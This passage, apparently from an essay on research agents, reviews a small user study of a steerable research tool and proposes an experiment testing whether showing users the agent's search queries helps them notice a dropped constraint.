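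*InterDeepResearch* (2026) gives users more ways to steer a research agent while it works. Fifteen people who often used such tools tried it, filled in a questionnaire and compared it with their favourite existing system. This study and the laptop study were both small, and neither compared people who saw the agent's queries with people who didn't, so they can't show whether seeing the queries helps people notice when the agent has dropped a constraint.

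A developer could test this by planting the same fault, such as a missing width, in searches for two groups of users. One group would see the queries and the other only the answer, and the developer would count how many people in each group noticed the fault before choosing a machine. A third group could see a short summary: "Freestanding, fits a 45 cm gap, under €500. No noise limit given." The summary takes a few seconds to read and needs no reply if it is correct. It would have to be based on the queries and checks the agent actually made, because a summary of the user's request would still list the 45 cm gap even if the search had dropped it.
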